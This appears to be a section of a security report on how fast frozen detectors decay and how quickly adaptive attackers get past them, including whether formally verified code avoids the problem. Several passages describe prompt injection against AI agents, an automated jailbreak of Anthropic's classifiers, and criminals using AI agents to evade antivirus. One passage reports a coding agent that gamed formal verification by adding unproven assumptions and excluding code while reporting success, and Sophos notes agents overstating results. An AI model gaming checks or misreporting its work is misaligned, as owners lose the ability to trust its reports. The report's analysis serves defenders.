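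Wrong labels may also explain some of the apparent decay in 2017. When Haque and colleagues rechecked that year's malware, 5% of it was no longer flagged by any antivirus product, and nearly half was flagged by fewer products than before. To check how much this mattered, they repeated the test with malware that exactly four products had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. The scores still fell steeply in every test, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause.

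### Why rates of decay differ

After a year, Trident's frozen classifier still caught about five in six malicious programs. The Android detectors caught about half after two or three years. The longer period explains some of this difference, but detectors of similar age can decay at very different rates.

Yang and colleagues tested four frozen classifiers on the same twelve months of Windows malware. They set each classifier to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of harmless programs in its own validation data. The classifiers had learned from three older collections. EMBER has about two million files and SOREL nearly twenty million, while the third, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, consists mostly of packed malware.

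| Training collection and type of classifier | F1 on its own validation data | F1 in June 2020 | F1 in September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL (2017–2019), decision trees | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| EMBER (2017–2018), decision trees | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.921 |
| SOREL (2017–2019), neural network | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.829 |
| Santa Barbara (mostly 2017–2018), decision trees | 0.921 | 0.832 | 0.560 |

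The breadth of the training data seems to matter a great deal. The Santa Barbara classifier was trained on a specialised collection and did badly from the start. The SOREL decision trees still scored 0.957 in September 2020, 17 months after their training data ended. Trident's frozen classifier scored 0.91 that month, although its training data was only a year old. It was trained on a single month of malware, while SOREL covers more than two years. The test sets differed, because the Berkeley researchers used only programs with behaviour reports, but the comparison suggests that a broad collection can make up for several months of age.

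The type of classifier matters too. The SOREL neural network and the SOREL decision trees were trained on the same files, yet the neural network lost far more accuracy by September, which surprised Yang and colleagues. They used both models as supplied by SOREL's makers, so the result may depend on how the makers trained them.

All four classifiers did worse in August and September 2020 than in June, so the malware in those months was harder for all of them. Harmless software can also cause a sudden rise in errors. In February 2020, the two SOREL classifiers wrongly flagged 4.8% and 6.7% of harmless programs, around fifty times the intended rate or more. By March, both rates were below 0.4% again. Describing the year as a steady monthly decline would leave out both events.

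The mix of malware families also differs between collections. Only ten families appear in every year of LAMDA from 2013 to 2024. Some, such as plankton, kept much the same features from year to year, while umpay changed sharply around 2017 and 2018. A collection with many stable families will make a frozen detector look more durable. Haque and colleagues also tested their four types of detector on API Graph, an older Android collection. LightGBM, trained on apps from 2012, scored 0.86 on apps from 2013 and 0.67 on apps from 2014, then levelled off at 0.68 on apps from 2015 to 2018. On LAMDA, the same type of detector kept getting worse.

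Studies also measure different things over different periods. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) tracked the scores a frozen Android classifier gave to apps. After ten months, the average malicious app scored on the harmless side of the threshold, while scores for harmless apps barely moved. *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (2021) tested methods that identify which family a Windows program belongs to, rather than whether it is malicious, and found that none scored above 0.45 after drift. *ADAPT* (2025) used a collection of PDF files that covers only ten weeks and shows less drift than longer Windows and Android collections.

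The owner of an email filter therefore can't use a decay rate from any of these studies to choose the refresh interval, T. The owner could get a better estimate from their own dated mail, by building a filter from messages up to last January, running it on each later month and seeing when recall begins to fall. Repeating this with several cutoff dates would show whether one bad month was typical.

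## How quickly does an attacker who adapts get past it?

An email provider can use time-stamped mail to estimate how fast its filter will drift, but not how long the filter would last against a spammer who is trying to beat it. That depends as much on the spammer's circumstances as on the filter. Evasion time, E, depends mainly on how much the attacker learns from each try, whether the attacker has a copy of the defender, how much money or effort each try takes, and what happens when somebody notices the attack.

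### What sets evasion time

A rough formula shows how these combine:

E = P + (n × t) / k

P is the time the attacker spends preparing, n is the number of tries needed, t is the time each try takes, and k is the number of tries the attacker can run at once. Suppose a spammer spends two days preparing and then needs 3,000 tries, each of which takes a minute. With one test account the tries take 50 hours, so E is about four days. With ten accounts they take five hours, and most of E is preparation.

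Feedback reduces n. If a filter displays a spam score instead of only delivering or blocking, the spammer can see whether a change helped even when the message is still blocked. The filter's owner can hide or delay the result, but in many systems honest users need it too, such as a customer who has to know before leaving the till that a card payment failed.

An attacker who has a copy of the defender can make tries faster and more privately. An email provider keeps its filter on its own servers, so a spammer has to send messages where the provider can see them. An antivirus company installs its product on customers' machines, so an attacker who gets a copy can test against it as fast as a computer allows. Reading the copy may even bring n down to one, as it could with Sublime's rule for scripts hidden in pictures. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, reported that in tests at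 TrustedSec, a security consultancy, language models had cut the time it takes to read the detection logic in five commercial security products from weeks to days.

A try against an email filter costs almost nothing, while a try against a bank's fraud rules may use up a stolen card. At one cent each, 3,000 tries cost $30 and a million cost $10,000. Either sum is worth paying only if the successful version will earn more than that before the owner blocks it.

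Penalties slow the attacker down. If the provider closes an account after 50 blocked messages, a spammer who needs 3,000 tries, nearly all of them blocked, will use up about 60 accounts. At ten minutes to open each one, that adds ten hours. The provider can also notice the blocked messages and start work on a new filter before the spammer succeeds. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330. But the attack ran on accounts exempt from bans and had taken months to develop.

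Attackers can often reuse their preparation. Someone who spends months building a tool may need only days to beat the next release, if the tool still works. An owner may therefore see the new release evaded much faster than the old one, even if it is no weaker.

### Attackers that learn from a fixed defender

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker that learns against a fixed defender with one that learns against a defender that is also learning. The defender is an AI agent, a language model that operates other software to carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money. The attacker can't change the user's request, but can plant instructions in material the agent reads during the task, such as a hotel's web page. An attack succeeds if the agent does the harmful thing the attacker wanted.

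The attacker was a program that used GLM-5.2, a general language model, to write attacks. In each round it wrote 15 attacks for every task, tried them on the agent, and used the results to decide where to search next. The agent was a much smaller model. In the runs where the defender learned, the researchers retrained it after each round on attacks from that round.

| What changed between rounds | Attacks that succeeded at the start | Attacks that succeeded at the end |
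|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 0% |
| Both, over ten rounds | 29.4% | 3.2% |

When only the defender learned, attack success fell to 4.5% within three rounds and later reached zero. The zero overstates how secure the defender was, because it had only learned to resist one fixed set of attacks. On separate test attacks, a defender trained this way failed 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for one trained against a learning attacker.

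The attacker-only run most closely resembles a frozen defender in service, and in that run the attacker's success rate more than doubled. Its success also depended on the feedback it received. A simpler attacker that learned only from whether each attack had worked levelled off at about 51%, while the full version also used information about how its successful attacks had unfolded.

The experiment measured how much more often the attacker succeeded with practice, so none of these figures shows how long it took to get past the defender. That happened almost at once, since more than a quarter of the attacks worked in the first round. A complete run with both sides learning took about 14 hours on eight high-end processors, and its roughly 2,000 calls to the attacker's model cost about $20. The researchers give no separate time for the run with a fixed defender, which was probably shorter because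 the defender needed no retraining.

The experiment tested an agent, so it is only an analogy for a spam filter or malware classifier. An agent has to follow some instructions and ignore others, often over many steps, which gives an attacker many places to interfere. A small classifier makes one decision per case, which leaves fewer openings, but it also captures less of the meaning of its input. An adapting attacker might therefore take more or less time to get past it than to get past the agent. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker who learns will do better over time against a defence that doesn't change, but it doesn't show how quickly a spammer would improve.

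Another test in the same paper comes closer to testing a frozen classifier. Yang, Ou and colleagues took 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a public test set, and reworded them by hand without changing what the attacker wanted or where the text appeared. They then tried both versions on agents protected by separately trained guards, which inspect incoming text or the agent's proposed actions and stay fixed. With a guard called TSGuard, the rewording raised the number of successful attacks from 4 to 26 (8.3% to 54.2%), which left the agent barely safer than one with no guard. With PIGuard, the number rose from 7 to 16 (14.6% to 33.3%).

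From the paper's description, the rewording doesn't seem to have needed a long series of queries, so a person with some skill might produce such attacks in an afternoon. But the researchers don't report how long the work took or whether they discarded any drafts. They also had a reason to look for weaknesses in the guards, since they were proposing a replacement. The sample is small, but the change for TSGuard is too large to attribute to chance.

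Practice against one defender may also help against another. The researchers saved attacks that their program had found during the run against a fixed agent and tried them on PIGuard, which the program had not learned from. Between 26% and 42% succeeded, depending on the kind of attack, compared with 17% for ordinary AgentDojo attacks. The two sets of attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough. If the effect is real, withholding feedback and copies protects an owner less than the formula implies, because an attacker can do most of the work beforehand on a similar product.

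Even the defender that had learned alongside an attacker lost some of its advantage once its training stopped and attackers could keep adapting. The researchers tested the finished version with AutoDojo and ASPI, two programs that adjust their attacks to whichever defence they face. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time with AutoDojo and 12.4% with ASPI, compared with 4.2% on the ordinary test. Both rates were lower than those for the other defences, so hardening before release seems to help.

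### Four generations of malware

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) studied the same contest with malware on an isolated network of virtual computers. Luo built a program that could change some of its own behaviour, and a defence that searched for it and shut it down. In each generation, several variants of the program ran on identical machines, and Luo recorded how long they survived and how many tasks they completed.

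In the first generation, the defence consisted of ordinary detection rules, which raised no alerts. Every variant survived, so the attacker could not learn which were better. Luo then introduced a defence that searched for the program every 90 seconds. It killed all nine variants in the second generation, and no variant lasted through the third. In the fourth, one of eight variants survived all three of its ten-minute runs and completed its tasks.

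The result fits the idea that attackers adapt to whatever stops them, but it needs considerable caution. Luo alone designed the attacker, the defence and the test. Luo calls the search blind, but between generations Luo chose which features the program could vary, having already worked out where the defence was weak. Three ten-minute runs can't show that a program would survive for a day. The number of generations also doesn't measure how long adaptation takes, because a generation could last an hour or a month depending on how quickly the attacker tests and rebuilds.

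### The React2Shell firewall rules

Real attackers rarely publish how many tries they needed. The response to React2Shell, a serious flaw in software that many websites use, is unusual because a company paid outsiders to get past its defences and then described what happened.

The flaw was in React, an open-source library for building websites. It let anyone on the internet make a vulnerable server run their instructions by sending it a request. The proper fix was for each site to install a corrected version. Until then, a web application firewall could protect the site by blocking incoming requests that matched the firewall's rules. Such a firewall is a frozen defender between updates. Human engineers were in charge of the rules, so this case shows how long rules last under attack, not how well a builder model writes them.

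A developer reported the React2Shell flaw to Meta, which created React, soon after Thanksgiving (27 November 2025). The React team published the flaw and a patch four days later, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. By then the major hosting companies had protections in place, because Vercel, which maintains a popular framework built on React, had warned them privately. Attackers could study the public code and had a strong reason to hurry. By mid-December, attacks had hit more than 60 organisations and nearly 200 working exploits were public, according to security companies quoted by CyberScoop.

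Vercel decided to buy bypasses before criminals could use them. Through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, it offered $50,000 for each distinct way past its firewall. HackerOne set up the programme in under six hours. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, published on 19 December 2025, gives the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 116 |
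| Reports submitted | 156 |
| Reports that Vercel accepted as valid | 38 |
| Distinct bypass techniques | 20 |
| Total paid | Over $1 million |
| Firewall updates in the first 48 hours | 20 |
| Average response to each finding | Two hours at first, later 30 minutes |

Vercel updated the rules twenty times in 48 hours, so each version lasted 2.4 hours on average. Vercel made the updates in response to bypasses, which means the rules were failing about as fast as engineers could repair them. But the average doesn't show how long one attacker needed, because many people were working at once (k in the formula was large). A researcher might have spent most of a day on a technique that would still have beaten the half a dozen versions Vercel released in that time.

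The pace then slowed. Most reports arrived in the first 24 hours, fewer in the next 24, and only a few more sophisticated ones over the following days. This resembles the run in which both sides of CoDeL learned and attacks became steadily less successful. A slowdown makes sense here because the rules guarded against a single flaw that every attack had to exploit, so each repair left fewer possible attacks. Spam filters have no such limit, since there are endless ways to advertise something. The researchers may also have lost interest once the easy $50,000 payments had gone.

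The 30-minute figure excludes the time needed to notice a bypass, because Vercel started counting when somebody reported one. A criminal would have kept quiet, leaving Vercel to discover the bypass itself. In this report's terms, Vercel measured the regeneration cycle, and response time, R, would normally be longer. At the peak, its firewall blocked 2.3 million exploit attempts in 24 hours, or about 48,000 every half hour. If a bypass had become common knowledge among attackers, each extra half hour before Vercel noticed could have let through that many attempts.

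Vercel could detect attacks that got through the firewall, because it had added a second protection inside the running application that stopped the flaw from working and raised an alert when one did. By the time of its account, this protection covered 96% of its platform's traffic, and Vercel concluded from the alerts that the firewall had been highly effective against real attackers. That is the company's own assessment, and Vercel doesn't say how many alerts there were. If that assessment is right, 20 ways past the rules existed, but criminals seldom found one in time to use it. Paying for bypasses would then have kept E for the paid researchers well below E for everyone else.

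Other companies also had to revise their rules. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025), an emergency notice dated 10 December, lists an improved version of an existing React2Shell rule. The rule's name ends in "2", which suggests that Cloudflare had already written at least one other. The notice also lists two new rules against related kinds of abuse. Cloudflare switched one on and shipped the other disabled, perhaps because a rushed update can itself cause an outage.

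The emergency lasted far longer than any one version of the rules. Talha Tariq, who led Vercel's response, told CyberScoop that the company worked on it around the clock for at least two weeks. After attacks peaked in late December, the security company GreyNoise's sensors were still recording 300,000 to 400,000 attempts a day. An owner facing a public flaw of this kind has to plan for a series of releases. Vercel said that firewall rules are only a stopgap until sites install the patch.

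### Criminals who test against security products

The paid researchers told Vercel what they found. Criminals have long done similar work in private, and AI systems could make it much faster.

In May 2026, the security company Sophos found an attacker doing this with AI agents. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes about a dozen agents working through Cursor, a commercial programming assistant. One agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. Some ran tests, and others wrote documentation or managed virtual machines. The attacker had security products from Sophos and CrowdStrike on separate machines, and a third machine without one for comparison. The agents built nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques, saved each result, and used it to guide the next attempt. Sophos later linked the same operator to ransomware and data theft.

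With copies of the products on their own machines, the attacker could test every attempt quickly and easily. Sophos says the agents "turned weeks of manual iteration into days", but the weeks are its estimate of how long a human developer would have taken. Nobody timed the work both ways, and Sophos doesn't report how long it took to get past any particular version of a product.

It isn't clear how often the attacker succeeded either. In *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, its first account of the case, Sophos wrote that the agents reported many failures at first and almost complete success after several rounds. But the recorded test output doesn't necessarily support that claim, and Sophos couldn't explain the difference. Language models sometimes overstate their success, so an attacker who believed these agents might have started a real attack with tools that didn't work. People also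 reviewed the results and directed the work throughout, so the AI system wasn't evading defences by itself.

Sophos discovered the operation because the attacker's test machine had registered under a real customer's account and the malicious files on it set off alerts. Many security products report back to the company that makes them, so testing against a copy of a defender isn't always private. These reports give the defender's owner one of the few chances to learn about an evasion before anyone uses it. An attacker can try to prevent the reporting, but this takes extra preparation and may make the test less realistic.

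One case can't show how common the practice is. Sophos could examine this one because the attacker left the whole project on a device the company could inspect. Sophos notes that AI assistance usually leaves no visible trace in an attack, so the true number of cases is probably higher than any security company can prove. The same report said that fully autonomous attacks had not yet been confirmed at scale.

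### AI agents on practice networks

Researchers also test AI agents as attackers on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. A typical test records how far an agent gets from a first foothold towards a goal, such as reading a protected file. Unless the range contains defenders, a high score doesn't show that the agent can get past them quickly.

AISI builds its own ranges. In the February talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had relied on public hacking puzzles, which were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. It was moving to custom networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. Without an active defender to respond, however, an agent can set off a monitoring tool's alarms as often as it likes and still reach its goal. AISI's 2026 range results are therefore evidence about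 evasion only where a defender could detect the agent and stop it. On other ranges, a high score shows that an agent can plan and carry out a long attack, but not that it can evade a defender.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests how AI defenders affect an attacker's success. The researchers first compared five leading language models as attackers on undefended networks. On other networks, they then ran an attacking agent with and without AI agents defending the same machines. Because the machines were the same, any consistent difference in the attacker's success would come from the defenders. But these defenders act live, so the comparison can't show how a frozen defender would do.

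### Which cases measured evasion time

None of these cases recorded E directly. React2Shell comes closest, since it shows that many skilled, well-paid people could keep finding ways past new firewall rules within hours. Luo counted generations, and Sophos estimated how much time the agents had saved. The other cases recorded success rates or costs.

Hours of effort can't replace a measured E. According to UK AISI, people had earlier spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. Working full time, a hundred people could put in those hours within a week, while one person would need almost two years. To estimate E from such a figure, an owner needs to know how many attackers to expect and how many hours each will spend.

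In the table, "money" means the attacker's spending except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Time | Queries or tries | Money | Feedback to the attacker | Was E measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeL, learning attacker and fixed agent | Not given separately; about 14 hours for a full run with both sides learning | 15 attacks per task in each round | Not given separately; about $20 in model calls for a full run | Detailed result of every attack | No, many attacks worked at once |
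| CoDeL, attacks reworded by hand | Not given | 48 reworded attacks | Not given | None described | No, success rates only |
| Luo, malware variants | Four generations, with ten-minute runs in the last | Eight variants, three runs each, in the last generation | Not given | Survival time and tasks completed | Only in generations |
| UK AISI, automated attack on a classifier | Months of development; running time not given | About 660,000 | About $330, excluding development | Blocked or not blocked | No, cost and queries only |
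| Vercel, paid attacks on firewall rules | Most reports within 24 hours; 20 updates in 48 hours | 156 reports; number of tries unknown | Over $1 million, paid by the defender | Whether a bypass worked | Partly, for a crowd and not for one attacker |
| Sophos, criminal testing with AI agents | Days instead of weeks, by Sophos's estimate | Nearly 80 modules; number of tries unknown | Not given | Verdicts from the attacker's own copies | No, estimate of time saved only |

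## Does verified code escape the problem?

Most of the attackers described so far succeeded by trying repeatedly until something worked. Verified code can make some of that searching pointless. If a proof establishes that a program never writes outside its own memory, no input can make it do so, however many tries (n in the formula for evasion time) the attacker makes.

If f is the program and S is the specification, the proof establishes that:

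For every input x, S(x, f(x)) is true

A classifier offers nothing comparable. Even with a recall of 98%, it misses some attacks, and an attacker can search for more like them.

### A parser with a proof

Suppose a company's payments office receives messages in which the first two bytes give the length of the text, n, and the text follows. The parser, the program that reads these messages, has 1,000 bytes of memory for the text. Suppose it copies n bytes without checking that n is at most 1,000. Two bytes can encode any length up to 65,535, so an attacker can send a message with n set to 60,000, and the parser will write up to 59,000 bytes over whatever is stored next to that memory.

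The builder model writes a more careful parser:

1. If fewer than two bytes arrived, reject the message.
2. Read n. If n is greater than 1,000, or greater than the number of bytes that arrived after the first two, reject the message.
3. Otherwise, copy n bytes and pass the text on.

The specification requires the parser to read only bytes that arrived and to write only to its own 1,000 bytes. The proof has two cases, which cover every possible message. If the parser rejects a message, it copies nothing. If it accepts one, n is at most 1,000 and at most the number of bytes available, so the parser reads and writes within bounds.

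Now a fraudster sends this text: "We have changed banks. Please pay this month's invoice to the account below." The message is short and its stated length is correct, so the parser accepts it and passes it on. The office then pays the fraudster, even though the proof about the parser is still valid.

### What a proof leaves open

This specification doesn't cover fraud or many other problems. Computer Things, a newsletter about software, gives the example of a function called "inc", short for increment, that subtracts one from a number instead of adding one. The function is provably correct if the specification only requires it to take and return a whole number. Real omissions are harder to spot. An encryption program can compute every answer correctly and still reveal its secret key through small differences in how long it takes.

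The verified parser also depends on code that nobody has verified. One program collects the bytes from the network, and another displays the text. If the program that collects the bytes has the same flaw as the careless parser, the attacker can exploit it before the bytes reach the verified parser.

A proof also rests on assumptions about the environment. For example, it may describe the source code, while the computer runs machine code compiled from it. A compiler bug or a fault in the memory chips could break a proven property.

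Requirements can also change after release. Suppose the office later pastes the text of each message into a database command. An attacker could then write text that the database treats as an instruction. The unchanged parser still meets its specification, but the office now needs a property that nobody asked for when the builder model wrote it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) groups these problems into a requirement gap, between what people want and what they write down, and a model gap, between the assumed world and the real one. It argues that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing system. More proofs won't help, because a proof takes the written requirements and the assumed world as given.

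### Faults in verified systems

Two studies searched verified software for faults and recorded where they found them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Their proofs cover the protocols, or rules, that keep the computers in agreement. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months of reading the code, damaging and duplicating network traffic, simulating disk errors, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

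| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool approved any program, even an incorrect one |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

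Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. One crash came from a function generated from verified code. The function's logic was correct, but it used up the available memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

Finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive because the researchers searched specifically for them. A sample of 555 bugs that users and developers reported over one year in four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. They attribute the difference to redundancy. A mistake in ordinary code is enough to cause a failure, but a mistake in verified code causes one only if a matching mistake in the specification or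 the prover hides it.

The other study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), used much more automated testing. They tested 11 compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. They generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the answers the compiled versions gave. If one version's answer differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler silently produced wrong code at some point.

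One of the compilers Yang and colleagues tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of its translation correct. The researchers found a handful of crashes, and six bugs in its unverified front end that made it produce wrong code without warning. Two more bugs came from a processor description that left out a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only compiler in which the researchers could find no wrong-code errors. Their random test programs lacked some features of the language, such as text and decimal numbers, so errors could remain there.

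### Programs that AI systems write and prove

Experts built these systems by hand over years, but language models can now do part of this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Across three languages for verified programming, the models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problem sets differ in size, so the gap between languages is only a rough guide to difficulty. On an earlier task, which required only verification in Dafny, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

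Larger programs are harder to verify because the proof of one part often relies on facts about another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. No agent finished the ten hardest, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs. The unfinished projects matter because one unproven specification can hide a serious bug. With more time or newer models, the totals would probably rise.

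Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the supplied code was wrong. This revealed several errors that people had missed in manual review. An AI system can therefore help check a specification, but only for contradictions and mismatches with the code. It can't prove that a consistent specification describes what the owner wanted.

For security software, the most detailed account is Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026). Philipp, an engineer at the German security company secunet, supervised agents as they wrote encryption and secure-connection software in a language called SPARK. An automatic prover established 49,280 statements about the code, about a tenth of them in a component that a person had written. For a few components, including common encryption routines, these statements showed that the code computed the right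 answer. For the rest, including every connection protocol, they showed only that the code would not fail in certain ways, such as by reading outside its memory.

Two faults survived verification because neither contradicted anything the prover had to check. The first was in FrodoKEM, an encryption routine that comes in several strengths. The agent's version encoded messages correctly only for the weakest. The second was in software for SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote computer. The agent swapped two values in the formula for a secret key, so the opening exchange with another computer appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. Philipp found the first fault with published test answers and the second by connecting to an independent SSH program.

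The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some statements that the agent couldn't prove, then reporting success. After Philipp noticed and banned this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof. An owner who doesn't trust the builder model can rely on a proof only if that model can't change the specification, add assumptions or choose what the prover checks. Philipp's agents wrote their own specifications, so a person had to review them.

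A separate model could do some of that checking. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted 46 faults in three services. A verifier that started without the builder's earlier work caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. It also flagged ambiguous specifications, though it occasionally required behaviour that the specification did not.

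### The lean-zip case

In 2026, a verified program written by AI agents faced the same kind of attack that CompCert had. Lean (2026) describes how an AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's tests and came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer set a Claude agent in April to find flaws in a program verified with Lean. The programmer removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program nearly 106 million times on altered files. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults in the code around it.

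One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified. Like the parser above, it used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with an enormous stated size could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program requested memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size. If that size was close to the largest number the computer could store, the sum wrapped round to a small one. The runtime then set aside about 23 bytes and tried to read a huge amount of data into them.

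The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the theorem about compression can't fully explain it. The theorem covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced, and an attacker can send a file that lean-zip would never produce. Much of the protection against memory faults probably comes from Lean, which prevents most of them in any program.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another fault affecting Lean's proofs, in a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. From that contradiction, the security company could "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. This worked only if a proof relied on running compiled code, which Lean reports as an extra assumption. The core proof checker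 was sound, and Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days. An owner should still read the list of assumptions before accepting a builder model's proof.

Such cases can lead to disputes about what "verified" means. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) lists 16 vulnerabilities in encryption projects from the company Cryspen, including unverified code, wrong specifications and false proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports that Cryspen had earlier written that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that the company has not yet verified all of its main library and that it documents which parts are verified. That answers the complaint about unverified code, but not the complaints about wrong specifications and false proofs, which would be failures of the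 verification itself.

### Why "malicious" has no complete specification

To prove that its filter blocks every malicious message, an email provider would first have to define "malicious" exactly. The message about changed bank details has the same text whether the account belongs to the supplier or to a thief, but it is fraudulent only if the account is the thief's. A filter that checks only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

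The provider could give the filter more information, such as a list of each supplier's accounts. An engineer could then prove that the filter blocks any payment request with an account missing from the list. But the filter would also block a genuine request from a supplier that had changed banks, and it could allow a fraudulent one if a thief had persuaded a clerk to update the list. Similarly, software that encrypts every file on a computer may be a security product or ransomware, depending on who installed it and who holds the key.

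The provider can still prove narrower properties, such as that the filter never alters a message or that it computes a classifier's score exactly as designed. A spammer who finds wording that scores low violates neither property. Proofs can remove whole classes of weakness from software, but a provider still needs a detector for harmful messages from people who use the software as intended.

### Would more verified software leave less to detect?

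A supporter of verification could reply that many attacks do depend on flaws, so enough verified software would leave much less for detectors to catch. Some of the earlier cases support this. The React2Shell firewall rules, for example, would have been unnecessary if someone had proved that no request could make a server run the sender's instructions.

Verified code would still leave the other defenders with most of their work. The emails in Sublime's tests impersonated a cryptocurrency exchange or announced a fake voicemail, and such messages can deceive a person even if the mail software has no faults. Anthropic's classifiers stop a model from giving dangerous answers to readable questions. Malware is a mixed case because some of it enters through a software flaw and some is installed by the user. A verified operating system could limit which files a malicious program can reach, but it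 couldn't determine whether the user was right to grant access.

A rough formula shows how much the reply depends on the mix of attacks:

Share of attacks remaining = 1 − f × v × (1 − s)

Here f is the share of successful attacks that exploit a kind of flaw that proofs can rule out, v is the share of those attacks that verified software would block, and s is the share of blocked attackers who find another way in. Suppose a company suffers 100 successful attacks a year, 40 of which exploit such a flaw. If verified software blocks half of the 40, and half of the blocked attackers get in through fraud or stolen passwords instead, 90 attacks remain. If it blocked all 40 and none of those attackers found another way in, 60 would remain. These numbers are invented, and a company whose attackers rely mainly on software flaws would gain far more.

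Coverage, v, is low today. In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) noted considerable disagreement about whether verification was practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) still describes verified software as the exception, and attributes this to the need for experts to write proofs by hand. That could change, because the paper also shows that an ordinary programming agent could write complete proofs without special tools. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) report machine-checked proofs for encryption code already in production. Philipp estimates that agents cut the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate rests on a single comparison between six hours of supervision and about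 six weeks of work by a junior developer.

If proofs took less work, developers would probably verify small components with clear specifications first, such as parsers and encryption routines. These are good places to start because they handle hostile input and their requirements change slowly. Detectors would benefit too. A spam filter has to open every message a spammer sends, so a memory flaw in its parser could give the spammer control of the mail server. Verifying the parser would prevent that attack, though a spammer who finds the right wording could still get an advertisement into the inbox.

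## What does one regeneration cycle cost, and how long does it take?

A spammer who finds wording that reaches the inbox can go on using it until the provider installs a new filter. Response time, R, is the sum of the delays in between:

R = D + L + G + V + S

D is the delay before anyone notices the evasion. L is the time engineers spend collecting and labelling examples, G is the time the builder model takes to generate a replacement, V is the time for testing, and S is the time for releasing the new version in stages. The regeneration cycle is the sum of L, G, V and S. In the earlier example it took four days, or 96 hours. Suppose labelling took 24 of those hours, generation 2, testing 24 and the staged release 46. A builder model ten times faster would shorten the cycle by less than two hours.

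### From noticing the evasion to keeping a way back

A frozen filter gives no sign when it misses something, so its owner has to find out from users' complaints, a second defence, or people paid to attack the filter. A general model can quickly sort complaints and group similar ones, but it can't speed up complaints from victims who haven't noticed anything yet, such as a cardholder who spots a stolen payment only when the monthly statement arrives.

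Engineers then need examples of the new attack and of harmless messages that resemble it, though perhaps not many. The monthly retraining in *Trident* typically used fewer than a hundred labelled files, which would take an analyst about eight hours at five minutes each. A better builder model can shorten this step by suggesting labels or writing extra examples. But some of its labels will be wrong, as some of Gemini's were in *Trident*, and a filter trained on them would reproduce the mistakes, so a person still has to check at least the doubtful labels.

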